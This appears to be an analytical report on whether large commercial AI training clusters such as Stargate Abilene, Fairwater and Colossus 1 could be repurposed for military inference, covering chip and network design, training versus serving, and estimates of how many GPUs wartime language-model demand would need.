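# Whether Large AI Training Clusters Can Be Repurposed for Military Inference and Analysis

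## What a training cluster is and what a war would ask of it

An AI training cluster is a very large group of chips connected by fast networks so that they can all work on one AI model at the same time. The leading AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, use clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, most of them in the United States. Armed forces have started to run AI models in combat. The United States used them to help find and strike targets in its 2026 war with Iran. A government that needed more computing power in wartime than its own sites hold would find a great deal of it in these commercial clusters. But their owners designed them for training, while most military computing involves running finished models on new data or doing calculations that have little to do with language models.

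### From chip to campus

The basic part of a training cluster is the accelerator, a chip built for AI that runs the same few operations on huge numbers of values at once. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, made mainly by Nvidia. Google designs its own accelerators, called TPUs, and Amazon has one called Trainium, while Meta, Microsoft and xAI rely mainly on Nvidia, according to Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements.

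Accelerators go into racks, metal cabinets a little taller than a person. According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale*, one rack at the company's Fairwater site near Atlanta holds up to 72 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs and draws about 140 kilowatts. A row draws about 1,360 kilowatts, which works out to nine or ten racks. Rows fill a data hall, a few halls make a building, and several buildings make a campus.

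OpenAI trained its GPT-5.5 model at the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, according to the company's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026). Crusoe built the campus, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that each of the eight buildings has room for about 50,000 Blackwell GPUs and has 103 megawatts of IT power, the electrical capacity for the computing hardware alone. The whole campus would therefore have roughly 400,000 GPUs and 824 megawatts of IT power.

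| Unit | Accelerators | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| Rack | 72 | 0.14 MW |
| Data hall | about 12,500 | about 26 MW |
| Building | about 50,000 | 103 MW |
| Campus | about 400,000 | 824 MW |

The rack figures come from Microsoft and are for the same generation of chip. The hall figures assume that each building is divided equally into four halls, because a state filing for Abilene's second building lists four. The numbers are reasonably consistent, since 50,000 GPUs fill about 700 racks, which at 140 kilowatts each draw 98 megawatts, close to the 103 megawatts that Epoch AI reports.

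That check also resolves an ambiguity in the builder's announcement. Crusoe (2025) said each building could hold up to 50,000 "GB200 NVL72s", Nvidia's name for the complete rack of 72 GPUs. Fifty thousand racks would draw 7 gigawatts, many times the power available to the whole campus, so the figure must refer to single GPUs. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) interprets the figure the same way.

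With cooling, lighting and other overheads added to its IT power, the Abilene site needs about 1.2 gigawatts, compared with an average of about 800 megawatts for the city of San Diego. All of these figures are estimates, and Epoch AI expects its IT power numbers to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true values about four times in five. Oracle confirmed in September 2026 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, and Epoch AI infers from the pace of construction that the last two came into operation around the start of November. At full size, Abilene is the third-largest AI data centre by IT power that Epoch AI knows of, behind Colossus 2 in Memphis (1,246 megawatts) and Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses (1,037 megawatts).

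### Training and inference

A language model is a long list of numbers, called weights, and training sets their values. A training run takes weeks or months and proceeds in steps. In each step, every accelerator takes its own slice of the training data and works out how the weights should change to fit that slice better. The accelerators then share their results and update the model together before the next step begins. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of its Azure cloud business, points out that if any part is slow, the rest of the accelerators sit idle until it catches up. An ordinary cloud data centre does not have this problem because it runs many small, unrelated programs, such as websites and email.

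Inference means running a trained model, whose weights no longer change, to get output. The model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, so a 300-word question from an intelligence analyst is about 400 tokens long. The model produces its answer one token at a time. Engineers call it "serving" a model when they run inference for many users at once.

Serving is far easier to split across racks than training. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, and a Fairwater rack has over 14 terabytes of memory that its GPUs can share. A single rack can hold the whole model with space left over for users' conversations. A second rack can hold another copy and serve other users without any contact with the first. If one rack fails, its users have to wait or move to another, whereas a failed rack during training can hold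 up the whole run.

Training and inference sometimes happen in the same buildings and on the same chips. Eassa writes in *As AI Grows More Complex, Model Builders Rely on NVIDIA* that OpenAI trained and deployed GPT-5.2 on the same types of Nvidia system, and Crusoe advertised the Abilene buildings for both uses. Modern training also includes a good deal of inference. Microsoft lists reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation among the jobs that Fairwater has to handle, and in both, a model has to produce output before anyone can train on it. The term "training cluster" therefore describes the main purpose for which the owner designed the site, and the machines may be doing other work on a given day.

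### The three networks

Inside a cluster, data travels over three networks, and they are very different in speed and purpose.

The scale-up network joins the accelerators within one server or rack. It is fast enough for 72 GPUs to share memory and behave much like a single large chip. Microsoft gives its bandwidth at Fairwater as 1.8 terabytes, which matches Nvidia's figure of 1.8 terabytes per second for each GPU, counting traffic in both directions.

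The scale-out network joins the racks into a training cluster and carries the results that accelerators exchange at every training step. Fairwater's runs at 800 gigabits a second for each GPU, or 0.1 terabytes a second in each direction. A GPU can therefore send data to other GPUs in its rack about nine times as fast as to a GPU in another rack. Microsoft built Fairwater on two storeys partly to shorten the network's cables. At Abilene, Crusoe planned to connect hundreds of thousands of GPUs on a single network across all eight buildings.

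The front-end network is separate from both and slower. It connects the servers to storage and the outside world. During training it carries fairly little traffic, mostly incoming training data and outgoing checkpoints, the saved copies from which a run can restart. During inference it carries every request and every answer.

Microsoft has also laid dedicated fibre between its Fairwater data centres in different states, so that a single training run can use more than one of them. Those lines don't run to military bases or satellite ground stations.

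### What armed forces would run

The US military already does some of this work on the Maven Smart System, its main AI software platform for intelligence and targeting, whose lead contractor is the data company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the system combines satellite and drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. Computer-vision models mark possible targets on the map, language models help analysts interpret them, and officers can choose and order a strike.

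Maven covers only part of what a country at war might want from a large cluster. The candidates fall into five groups:

- Language models for staffs and analysts take in reports, orders, intercepted documents and typed questions, and put out summaries, answers and draft plans.
- Imagery and video analysis takes in satellite pictures and drone footage, and puts out labels that mark vehicles, buildings or people and where they are.
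- Signals analysis takes in recordings of radio and radar emissions, and puts out transcripts, translations and the type and position of each transmitter.
- Simulation takes in a description of a physical object or of opposing forces, and puts out a prediction of how the object will behave or how the fight may go, often over thousands of repeated runs.
- Cyber operations take in program code and information about networks, and put out a list of flaws together with the code to exploit or repair them.

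Several of these tasks use the output of others. A former technology chief of the Maven programme, cited by CSIS, says language models can look for patterns over time in thousands of detections from computer-vision systems.

Captain Kyle Dotterrer, an Army research scientist who writes for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that armed forces need to run inference continuously and at scale, but also need sustained computing power for the experiments that turn a general model into a tool for target recognition or logistics. These experiments are a kind of training, though usually much smaller than the original training run.

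Dotterrer thinks many military applications will run in commercial data centres, but others have to run on ships, in aircraft and at forward bases where the connection is poor or the enemy has cut it. Those applications depend on local hardware, so another 100,000 GPUs in Texas would not directly help them.

### The whole cluster or a slice of it

A government could take over a whole cluster, or only a few halls while the owner keeps working in the rest. A partial takeover is at least as natural technically as the full takeover people tend to picture in public debate, because a data centre can handle more than one job at a time. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) notes that operators can run many jobs side by side or divide a site among several users.

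OpenAI's largest training run so far produced GPT-6 Astra. The company used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). That many GPUs would fill two Abilene buildings or slightly more, about a quarter of the campus as it now stands. The share was higher at the time, since no more than six buildings were running when the model came out in early September.

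It matters a lot which part of the campus a government takes. One building is an eighth of the campus. If that building was serving customers or running small experiments, the big training run continues and those users lose capacity. If it was one of the two or three buildings in the run, the developer has to stop, find replacement chips elsewhere on the campus, or continue more slowly with what is left. Taking the whole campus halts everything on it and gives the government about 400,000 accelerators, though it may need far fewer.

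Large AI data centres have some spare capacity, but it is hard to say how much. Epoch AI puts their average power consumption at 60 to 80 per cent of capacity and attributes the gap to idle time and maintenance. Chips under maintenance would be unavailable for military work too.

If the military took only a slice of a site, it would have to share a building, a power supply and perhaps a network with a commercial tenant. At Abilene, a government would also have to deal with one company as builder, another as chip owner and a third as user. Whole clusters do sometimes serve a company other than their owner, as when Anthropic uses Colossus 1, which SpaceXAI owns.

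### Six tests

Whether a cluster could do a particular military job depends on the answers to six questions, which vary with the workload. A site might have excellent chips for analysing drone video but no practical way to get the video.

1. Do the chips suit the work? AI models get by with numbers of 16, 8 or even 4 bits, and chip designers have put most of their effort there. Much physical simulation relies on 64-bit arithmetic, known as FP64. The usual yardstick for comparing sites is no help on this point. Abilene rates at about a million "H100-equivalents", a unit based on Nvidia's older H100 chip, but the unit counts 8-bit operations only.

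2. Does the network suit it? Training leans hardest on the scale-out network. Thousands of separate requests lean on the front-end network, which the owner may have sized for much lighter traffic. A large simulation, on the other hand, may need its processors to exchange results constantly, rather as training does.

3. Can the data reach the site? A typed question is a few kilobytes and can travel over almost any link. Raw video from many drones is another matter, particularly when it starts thousands of kilometres away and the enemy is jamming radio links or attacking cables. The answer also has to get back in time to be of use.

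4. May the site hold the data? Secret material can go only into buildings, networks and systems with accreditation, the official approval to handle it. This is a matter of law and security procedure, and a cluster can fail here even if its hardware is ideal.

5. How fast can the operators make the switch? The clock has to cover stopping the old work, loading the new models and software, testing them and connecting the users. For a sense of the pace that the Pentagon would like, Dotterrer cites its directive to integrate commercial AI models within thirty days of their public release. That deadline concerns new models on systems that the military already uses, and a cluster that has never had a military user starts from further back.

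6. What happens to the interrupted run? A developer that stops halfway has already spent weeks or months of time on perhaps 100,000 chips. It needs a good checkpoint to avoid losing that work, and it needs suitable machines to come back to. Competitors who kept their clusters would carry on in the meantime. The record for the largest AI data centre by computing power has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's reckoning, so on that trend a run that resumed after seven months would do so in a world where the biggest site was twice as large.

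## Chips and interconnect: what training needs and other work does not

Accelerators have to share results at every step of training, so a network good enough for training is more than enough for most serving. But an owner who bought the same number of chips for serving and spread them across many ordinary data centres would have great trouble training a large model on them.

### Why the chips have to keep in step

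The simplest way to divide up a training run is data parallelism. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, explain how it works. Each group of accelerators has its own copy of the model and receives its own batch of training data. A step then goes as follows:

1. Each copy reads its batch and predicts the text in it.
2. Each copy works out how far its predictions were off and computes a gradient, a list with one number per weight that gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error.
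3. All the copies exchange their gradients and combine them. Engineers call this exchange an all-reduce.
4. Every copy changes its weights by the same combined amount, so all of them are identical again, and the next step begins.

No copy can skip the exchange. If each copy updated its weights using only its own gradient, the weights would diverge, and the cluster would be training many slightly different models. So every copy waits until the slowest one has finished.

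Large models make this worse because a copy doesn't fit on one GPU. Engineers split each layer's weights over several GPUs and put different layers on different groups of GPUs, which pass data from one group to the next. One slow GPU then delays its layer, which delays its whole copy of the model and, in turn, every other copy in the cluster.

### How much data crosses the network

Suppose the model has 2 trillion weights and each copy occupies one rack of 72 GPUs, like those at Fairwater. At two bytes per number, a common choice in training, the gradient is 4 terabytes per copy, or about 56 gigabytes per GPU. The exchange takes two passes: the GPUs first send each other pieces of their gradients and add them up, then send the results back. Each GPU sends roughly its whole share in each pass, so it sends about 111 gigabytes per step and receives the same amount.

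Fairwater's scale-out network moves 0.1 terabytes a second for each GPU in each direction, so the exchange takes about 1.1 seconds. Across 100,000 GPUs, the traffic totals 11 petabytes per step, and a long run has hundreds of thousands of steps. Real runs divide their models in more complicated ways, so these figures are rough.

A step of a large training run typically lasts several seconds, and engineers try to send the gradients while the GPUs are still computing. This is feasible if the exchange takes 1.1 seconds. On a network a tenth as fast, it would take 11 seconds, and the GPUs would spend most of their time waiting.

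Delay matters as well as volume. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes the network that Meta designed for clusters of this size, which cover several buildings. Compared with a message between two GPUs in one rack, a message to another rack nearby takes 7 times as long, one to another zone of the building 15 times, and one to another building 30 times. Meta also had to widen the links between zones. In its earlier network for Llama 3, the GPUs in a zone could send 7 times as much data as the links out of the zone could carry, and Meta reduced that ratio to 2.8.

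Meta's network has three layers of switches within a building. Microsoft designed Fairwater with only two layers of Ethernet switches, so a message passes through fewer of them.

### Slow chips

Engineers call a chip or server that lags behind the rest a straggler. Lin and colleagues studied 3,079 training jobs that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, ran in the first five months of 2024, each on at least 128 GPUs. They simulated how fast each job would have run without stragglers. Stragglers slowed 42.5 per cent of the jobs by at least 10 per cent, and the worst-affected jobs wasted 45 per cent of their computing resources.

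Uneven division of the model, differences in text length between batches, and software pauses to clear memory caused the delays more often than broken hardware did. ByteDance gave each job GPUs of a single type, so mixed chips can't explain the delays. *Straggler Tolerant and Resilient DL Training on Homogeneous GPUs* (2025) also found stragglers among identical chips, where uneven use of ordinary processors and network bandwidth delayed training by 32 per cent.

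A cluster with several generations of chip has this problem by design, unless its engineers give the slower chips less work.

### Inference splits into independent copies

Copies of a finished model have no gradients to exchange, so each rack can serve users independently. At one byte per weight, the 2-trillion-weight model fills 2 of the roughly 14 terabytes of memory in a Fairwater rack, leaving about 12 for users' conversations. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs could run a separate copy on each of its roughly 1,390 racks. If the scale-out network failed completely, each rack could still answer its own users as long as the front-end network worked.

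A rack has enough memory for six copies, with some room to spare. But the copies would share the same 72 chips, so the rack would not produce six times as much text.

The calculation is less favourable on older hardware. A typical server with Nvidia's H100 chip has eight GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 640 gigabytes in all. The same model needs at least four of these servers, which must exchange data over the scale-out network for every token they produce. A cluster of H100s can still run hundreds or thousands of separate copies, but each copy depends on a small part of that network.

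### When serving needs the wider network

Even owners of the newest racks sometimes spread one copy of a model over several of them. Many large models use a design called mixture of experts, which divides much of the model into sub-networks, or experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Spreading the experts over more GPUs lets each GPU store fewer of them and process more tokens for each one at once. But if the experts sit in different racks, a token's intermediate values have to travel between racks to the right experts and back. *Collective Communication for Distributed LLM Systems* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers training and serving clusters in one survey because both depend on exchanges among groups of GPUs.

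Expert traffic is much lighter than gradient traffic. Si and colleagues put it at a few megabytes per operation, so little that preparing the message can take longer than sending it. But each token requires many of these operations, so the small delays add up. Meta's improved communication software cut the time its Llama 4 Maverick model took to generate text by 15 to 80 per cent, depending on how the engineers had distributed the model.

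The other use is moving cached context. As a model processes a conversation, it stores intermediate results for each token so that it doesn't have to reprocess everything for each new word. Some operators use one group of GPUs to process prompts and another to generate answers, so they have to send this cache from the first group to the second. At 100 kilobytes per token, a plausible size for a large model, a 100,000-token file produces a 10-gigabyte cache. One GPU's link at Fairwater could send it in a tenth of a second.

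| Work | What crosses the scale-out network | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Training a 2-trillion-weight model | Gradients and combined results | About 111 GB from each GPU, every step |
| Serving, one copy per rack | Nothing between copies | None |
| Serving, experts in several racks | Intermediate values for each token | A few MB per operation, many times per token |
| Moving a 100,000-token conversation | Cached context | About 10 GB, once |

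An operator could usually avoid this traffic by keeping each copy of the model within a rack, though this would be somewhat less efficient. Computer-vision models are generally small enough to fit on one GPU, so image analysis is even easier to divide among GPUs. Large physical simulations are the main exception among the military workloads.

### Why a scattered fleet trains badly

If the owner of those 1,390 racks had spread them over 100 ordinary data centres, each connected to the others at 400 gigabits a second, it would make little difference to serving. Some users would get faster answers from a nearby site.

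Training would be much slower. The racks at each site could add up their gradients locally, but the site would still have to send about 8 terabytes to the other sites at every step, which takes 160 seconds on such a connection. If each step takes six seconds of computation, and a single large cluster can exchange its gradients during that time, the scattered fleet would be almost 28 times slower, and a three-month run would take about seven years.

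Better training methods can shrink this gap. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains on its own for many steps before the sites combine their results. If they exchanged data once every hundred steps, the 160 seconds would average out at 1.6 seconds per step. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a version that also removes the waiting. Each group of machines works at its own pace, and a central program merges the updates as they arrive. In the developers' tests, the resulting models did about as well as models from ordinary synchronous training, and training continued through repeated hardware failures that the developers caused deliberately.

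Lin and colleagues had written a year earlier that few companies used asynchronous training because they worried about its effect on accuracy. The new results considerably weaken that concern. But the companies with the largest runs are still spending heavily on fast links between their buildings, which suggests they don't yet want to do without them. For now, a government could turn a training cluster into a serving fleet much more easily than it could do the reverse.

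### Whether the software will run

A chip that suits a job is of little use without software written for that chip. Engineers have spent years tuning AI programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform for its GPUs. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips have their own compilers and libraries and can't run CUDA code.

A finished model's weights are just numbers, so they can move to any accelerator with enough memory. The description of the model's structure also carries over fairly well if its developers wrote it in a general framework such as PyTorch. Most of the porting work is in the small, low-level programs that do the arithmetic at full speed and the libraries that send data between chips. These may need rewriting even when the brand of chip stays the same. Meta found Nvidia's standard communication library too limited for training at Llama 4's scale and developed its own extended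 version, which started a training job up to 11 times as fast at 96,000 GPUs.

Some developers have already done this work for several kinds of chip. By its own account, Anthropic trains and runs its Claude models on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, and assigns each job to the chips that suit it best. The company's filing for its stock market listing describes a software layer that distributes work across these chips and AMD's GPUs. The layer took "years of significant investment to build", Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

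How easily the armed forces could use a training cluster depends on whose software they want to run. The cluster owner's language model already runs there. If the armed forces bring their own programs for analysing drone video or radio signals, and those programs use CUDA, they could probably run on the Nvidia chips at Abilene or Colossus with modest changes. Amazon's New Carlisle site uses Trainium chips, so the same programs would need to be rewritten and tested before they could be used there. Coding agents have made the rewriting much faster, but someone still has to check that the new version finds the same vehicles in the same pictures.

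### Colossus 1

Colossus 1 in Memphis is the best public example of a large training cluster changing hands and purpose. Elon Musk's AI company xAI built it in 122 days to develop its Grok models. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, acquired xAI early in 2026. On 6 May the combined business, under the name SpaceXAI, announced that Anthropic would use the cluster.

Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* says the company would get all of the site's computing capacity, more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and over 300 megawatts, "within the month". Anthropic would use it to serve Claude subscribers, and raised several usage limits the day it announced the deal. SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) confirms the number of GPUs and their purpose, says the site has H100, H200 and GB200 chips, and advertises the cluster for training, inference and scientific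 simulation.

SpaceX filed its prospectus two weeks later. In the passage Willison (2026) quotes, the company says it was training Grok 5 at its newer cluster, Colossus II, and that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at both sites, with a lower fee in May and June while capacity increased. Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown said the company would add GB200 chips at the newer site during June, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. By the final prospectus on 12 June, the contract covered about 325,000 GPUs.

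The published record therefore supports a handover of Colossus 1 in about a month, with further capacity elsewhere the following month. Neither company has published the date when the last GPU at Colossus 1 began serving Claude.

The terms of Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX show how hard it can be to take such a cluster back from a tenant. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two sets of filings. In June, either side could end the agreement on 90 days' notice after the first three months. By October, the deal had grown. Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion, and neither side could give notice until early 2027. Musk has said that SpaceX "might need it back at some point" if computing power becomes very scarce. Under the October terms, he would have to wait months to get it, and so would a government that relied on the contract alone.

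When staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission asked about the Anthropic contracts, SpaceX's lawyers answered that the computing capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" if the deal ended. They had a reason to say so, since it helped them argue that SpaceX didn't depend on the contracts and need not file them. But SpaceX does have another large customer in Google, which pays it about $920 million a month for computing power, according to *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026).

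### Why SpaceX gave the cluster up

SpaceX's prospectus describes the deal as a way to earn money from unused capacity, and Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* quotes an analyst who thinks the site was larger than Grok's users required. In *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It* (Ludlow, 2026), people familiar with the matter gave a more technical reason. They said SpaceX wanted to train on three campuses at once but ran into delays on the links between Colossus 1 and the other two, which are more than ten miles away. Ageing network equipment and a mixture of chip generations made the problem worse.

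Distance alone was probably a small part of the problem. Light travels through ten miles of optical fibre in about 80 microseconds, while a training step takes several seconds. But each step includes many messages that must wait for earlier ones, and old switches or low-bandwidth links would slow each one.

A more dramatic claim is that Colossus 1 was inefficient because it mixed different kinds of chips. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* cites analysts at the South Korean firm Mirae Asset Securities, who estimate that the site has 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s. According to the article, the fast chips had to wait for the slow ones, so xAI used only 11 per cent of its theoretical computing power, compared with 40 per cent or more at Meta and Google.

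The mix of chips can explain only a small part of the fall in utilisation to 11 per cent. An H200 calculates at the same speed as an H100 but has more memory, and a GB200 is about 2.5 times as fast, so the whole cluster is as fast as about 250,000 H100s. If every chip did the same amount of work and waited for the slowest, the cluster would perform like 220,000 H100s, a loss of 12 per cent. That would reduce a utilisation of 40 per cent to about 35.

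The article also says the straggler effect becomes "exponential" at this scale. Lin and colleagues found no tendency for stragglers to slow larger jobs more than smaller ones, although only 3.6 per cent of the jobs in their study used 5,000 GPUs or more.

The 11 per cent figure comes from a report in The Information and appears to cover all of xAI's chips, not just those in Colossus 1. Axios points out that nobody outside xAI knows how much of the gap came from inefficient software and how much from a lack of users.

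The mixture of chips, whatever it is, would matter much less for Anthropic's purpose. A server with older chips produces text more slowly than a new one, but it doesn't slow the new one down. An operator can send the older server fewer requests or give it a smaller model.

The handover was easier than a wartime one would be. SpaceX was already training Grok 5 elsewhere, and neither company has reported interrupting a run to make room. Anthropic's customers sent ordinary commercial data over the internet, so no one had to approve the building for classified data. Anthropic also had years of experience with Nvidia's chips and a finished product to run on them. 512 Pixels' *Anthropic Taking Over All Capacity of xAl's First Memphis Data Center* notes that Anthropic only leased the capacity and did not take over the data centre. A defence ministry with its own software and classified data would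 have much more to do in that month.

### Microsoft's fungible fleet

SpaceX found a new use for Colossus 1 after building it, whereas Microsoft plans for changes of use from the start. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, describes a "fungible fleet" of data centres that can switch between initial model training, later refinement, synthetic data generation and inference. If demand for one of these uses falls, the company wants to reassign the machines to another.

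According to *Infinite scale*, Microsoft's account of Fairwater, all traffic used to go over the scale-out network, whatever the job required. The company can now keep the most urgent exchanges within a rack, use the scale-out network for traffic within the site, and send data that can tolerate more delay over its fibre to other sites.

This flexibility costs money, because racks used for inference during the day still have training-grade links. Microsoft accepts the cost to keep expensive GPUs busy. A government that needed part of the fleet would also benefit, because the operators would already have the software to clear a group of racks and start a different AI job on them, and would know from experience how long that takes.

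## Running language models: how many chips wartime demand would take

About 50 GPUs could have handled all of the US military's language-model use on its busiest day of such use in the Iran war, at the rate a Chinese AI company reached in early 2025. Allowing for more demanding models, peak hours and spare capacity raises the number to a few thousand, still only a few per cent of a 100,000-GPU cluster. A war with China could require many more, especially if the armed forces come to rely on software agents that work without waiting for a person to type.

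### How a cluster serves a model

Before anyone can use a model, the operator has to load its weights from storage into the GPUs' memory. Memory size is the limit at this stage. If a rack can read 50 gigabytes a second from storage, it loads a 2-terabyte model in 40 seconds. The weights then stay in memory, so loading adds almost nothing to the time each answer takes.

Next, the model processes the prompt, a stage engineers call prefill. It can process all the prompt's tokens at once, and the chip's arithmetic speed limits how fast this stage runs. Each token takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every weight it uses. The V3 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek has 671 billion weights, but it is a mixture of experts, and each token uses only 37 billion of them, according to Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025). That makes about 74 billion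 operations per token. A 10,000-token intelligence report needs about 740 trillion operations, which would take one H100 nearly 0.4 seconds at its top 8-bit speed.

The model then writes its answer one token at a time, in a stage called decode, because each token depends on the one before. For every new token, the chips have to fetch the weights from memory again but do very little arithmetic with them, so memory bandwidth usually limits the speed. In an example from *InferenceX Articles*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, the Chinese model GLM-5 needs 42 gigabytes of weights per token at 8 bits. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs can read 64 terabytes a second, so it could write at most about 1,500 tokens a second for a single user. The fastest software that SemiAnalysis tested reached 494, because small delays inside the chips also add up.

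Serving one user at a time is very wasteful, because chips can use each set of weights they fetch to produce tokens for many users, a practice called batching. The more users share a batch, the longer each of them waits. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis measured, each GPU produced about 5,900 tokens a second when each user received 25 tokens a second, but only about 200 when each user received 260.

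Mixture-of-experts models need especially large batches. Different users' tokens go to different experts, so the chips read nearly all 671 billion weights at each step, and it takes more users to spread out the reading time.

Memory size also limits the batch, because each user's cached context takes up space. A Fairwater rack with 12 terabytes of free memory could hold the caches for about 1,200 long files, at 10 gigabytes each.

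Operators that use separate groups of GPUs for reading prompts and writing answers can move chips between the groups in software. This would help with staff work, which often involves long documents and short answers. DeepSeek also moves servers between serving and training every day, returning some of them to its researchers at night when usage falls.

### What the US military used in the Iran war

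The United States struck about 13,000 targets in Operation Epic Fury, its 38-day air campaign against Iran. Use of Maven peaked at about 20 billion tokens in a day, a Pentagon spokesperson said in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. Peak daily use had risen by 4,425 per cent, so the earlier peak was about 440 million tokens. Processing a single token takes tens of billions of mathematical operations, although the article describes tokens as the operations themselves.

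Officials have given several other figures, which count different things:

- Agentic workflows, in which a model carries out a task in several steps, used 894 million tokens a day. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave this number in a speech covered in DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute ‘bottleneck’ that could hinder AI proliferation*. He did not say whether it was an average or a peak.
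- Maven's users process nearly 2 billion tokens a day on the top-secret network alone. Stanley said so in a court statement about a power plant that supplies xAI's data centres, as Terrill (2026), in *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury*, reports. The filing came out in June, after the campaign, and describes daily use on one network.
- The number of users rose four-fold and "daily AI data consumption" eight-fold, according to Stanley's *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), which he gave to a House subcommittee in May. Data consumption may include images and other material that no language model reads.
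- Classified use rose by 89 per cent from one month to the next, and unclassified use by 38 per cent. The spokesperson gave these figures alongside the token peak, but they can hardly be counts of tokens, given how much faster tokens grew.

Adding the 2 billion or the 894 million to the 20 billion would probably count the same tokens twice. The basis for the four-fold rise in users is also unclear. Stanley put Maven's users at over 50,000 in May. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that another Pentagon official, James Mazol, said in September that there had been about 50,000 in January and were now over 100,000. If both men are right, the number barely changed between January and May, so Stanley's four-fold figure must start from an earlier date or measure something else. In his speech, he applied the same figure to "all network utilization".

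The 20 billion tokens is the best figure for sizing a cluster, because the operator needs enough chips for the busiest day. It works out to 400,000 tokens for each of 50,000 users. Breaking Defense reports that a civilian power user who writes code with AI can use up to 250,000 a day, so some of Maven's tokens probably came from automated processing of reports.

The Pentagon's general chatbot service, GenAI.mil, has far more users but adds little to the demand for chips. It had 1.3 million users and had handled 57 million prompts by late May, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). It opened in December, so that is about 350,000 prompts a day. Even if each prompt used 5,000 tokens, including attached documents, the total would be less than a tenth of Maven's peak.

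Three weeks later, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that 1.5 million people were using AI every day (DefenseScoop, 2026). Most of them probably used it much less often, since the prompt count works out to 44 per user in more than five months. Use has grown since then, with more than 2 million users in one week in September (Graham, 2026).

### From tokens to chips

DeepSeek has published figures for a full day of serving its V3 and R1 models, starting at noon on 27 February 2025. DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) reproduces them. The models read 608 billion tokens and wrote 168 billion, 776 billion in all. On average, 226.75 servers did the work, each with eight H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The calculation for Maven's peak is short:

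- 776 billion tokens ÷ 1,814 GPUs = 428 million tokens per GPU per day
- 20 billion tokens ÷ 428 million = 47 GPUs

The busiest day of the air campaign therefore produced less than 3 per cent of the traffic that one Chinese company handled on a single day a year earlier.

DeepSeek's figures are consistent with each other. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reports that each server read 73,700 tokens a second or wrote 14,800, so writing a token took about five times as much hardware as reading one. At those speeds, the day's traffic would take 95 servers for reading and 131 for writing, or about 227 in total.

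An outside team has come close to these speeds. In LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), engineers who develop the serving software SGLang ran the model on 96 H100s. Each server read 52,300 tokens a second or wrote 22,300. At the SGLang team's speeds, and with DeepSeek's mix of reading and writing, Maven's peak would take 46 GPUs.

Nobody outside the Pentagon knows Maven's mix of cached input, new input and output. More than half of DeepSeek's input was text its system had already processed and could retrieve from a cache. If none of Maven's input could be reused this way, peak demand would take about 84 GPUs. It would take about 125 if the models had written all 20 billion tokens and read nothing, which is implausible.

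Reply speed makes a bigger difference. DeepSeek's users received 20 to 22 tokens a second, as Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) notes. That is already faster than people read, but an agent that has to finish a long task may need more. SemiAnalysis publishes R1's speed on different chips, both at 50 tokens a second per user and at the highest total output. The pages for the B300, the H200 and the H100 give these requirements for 20 billion tokens a day:

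| GPU | GPUs needed at 50 tokens/s per user | GPUs needed at highest output |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 3,120 | 168 |
| H200 | 236 | 78 |
| B300 | 130 | 15 |

The H100 does badly at the faster speed, probably because R1's weights don't fit in one eight-GPU H100 server. The same work takes less than a tenth as many H200s, which have more memory. At a site like Colossus 1, where most of the chips are reportedly H100s, the operator could accept slower replies or keep urgent work on the newer chips.

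Larger models need more chips, but still a manageable number. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, tested a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion weights on B200s. At 50 tokens a second per user, the chips produced nearly 500,000 tokens a second for each megawatt of power, including cooling and other overheads. At that rate, Maven's peak demand would need 213 GPUs and a little under half a megawatt. When the model came out six weeks earlier, the same chips produced only 300,000 tokens a second per megawatt, and the whole gain came from better software.

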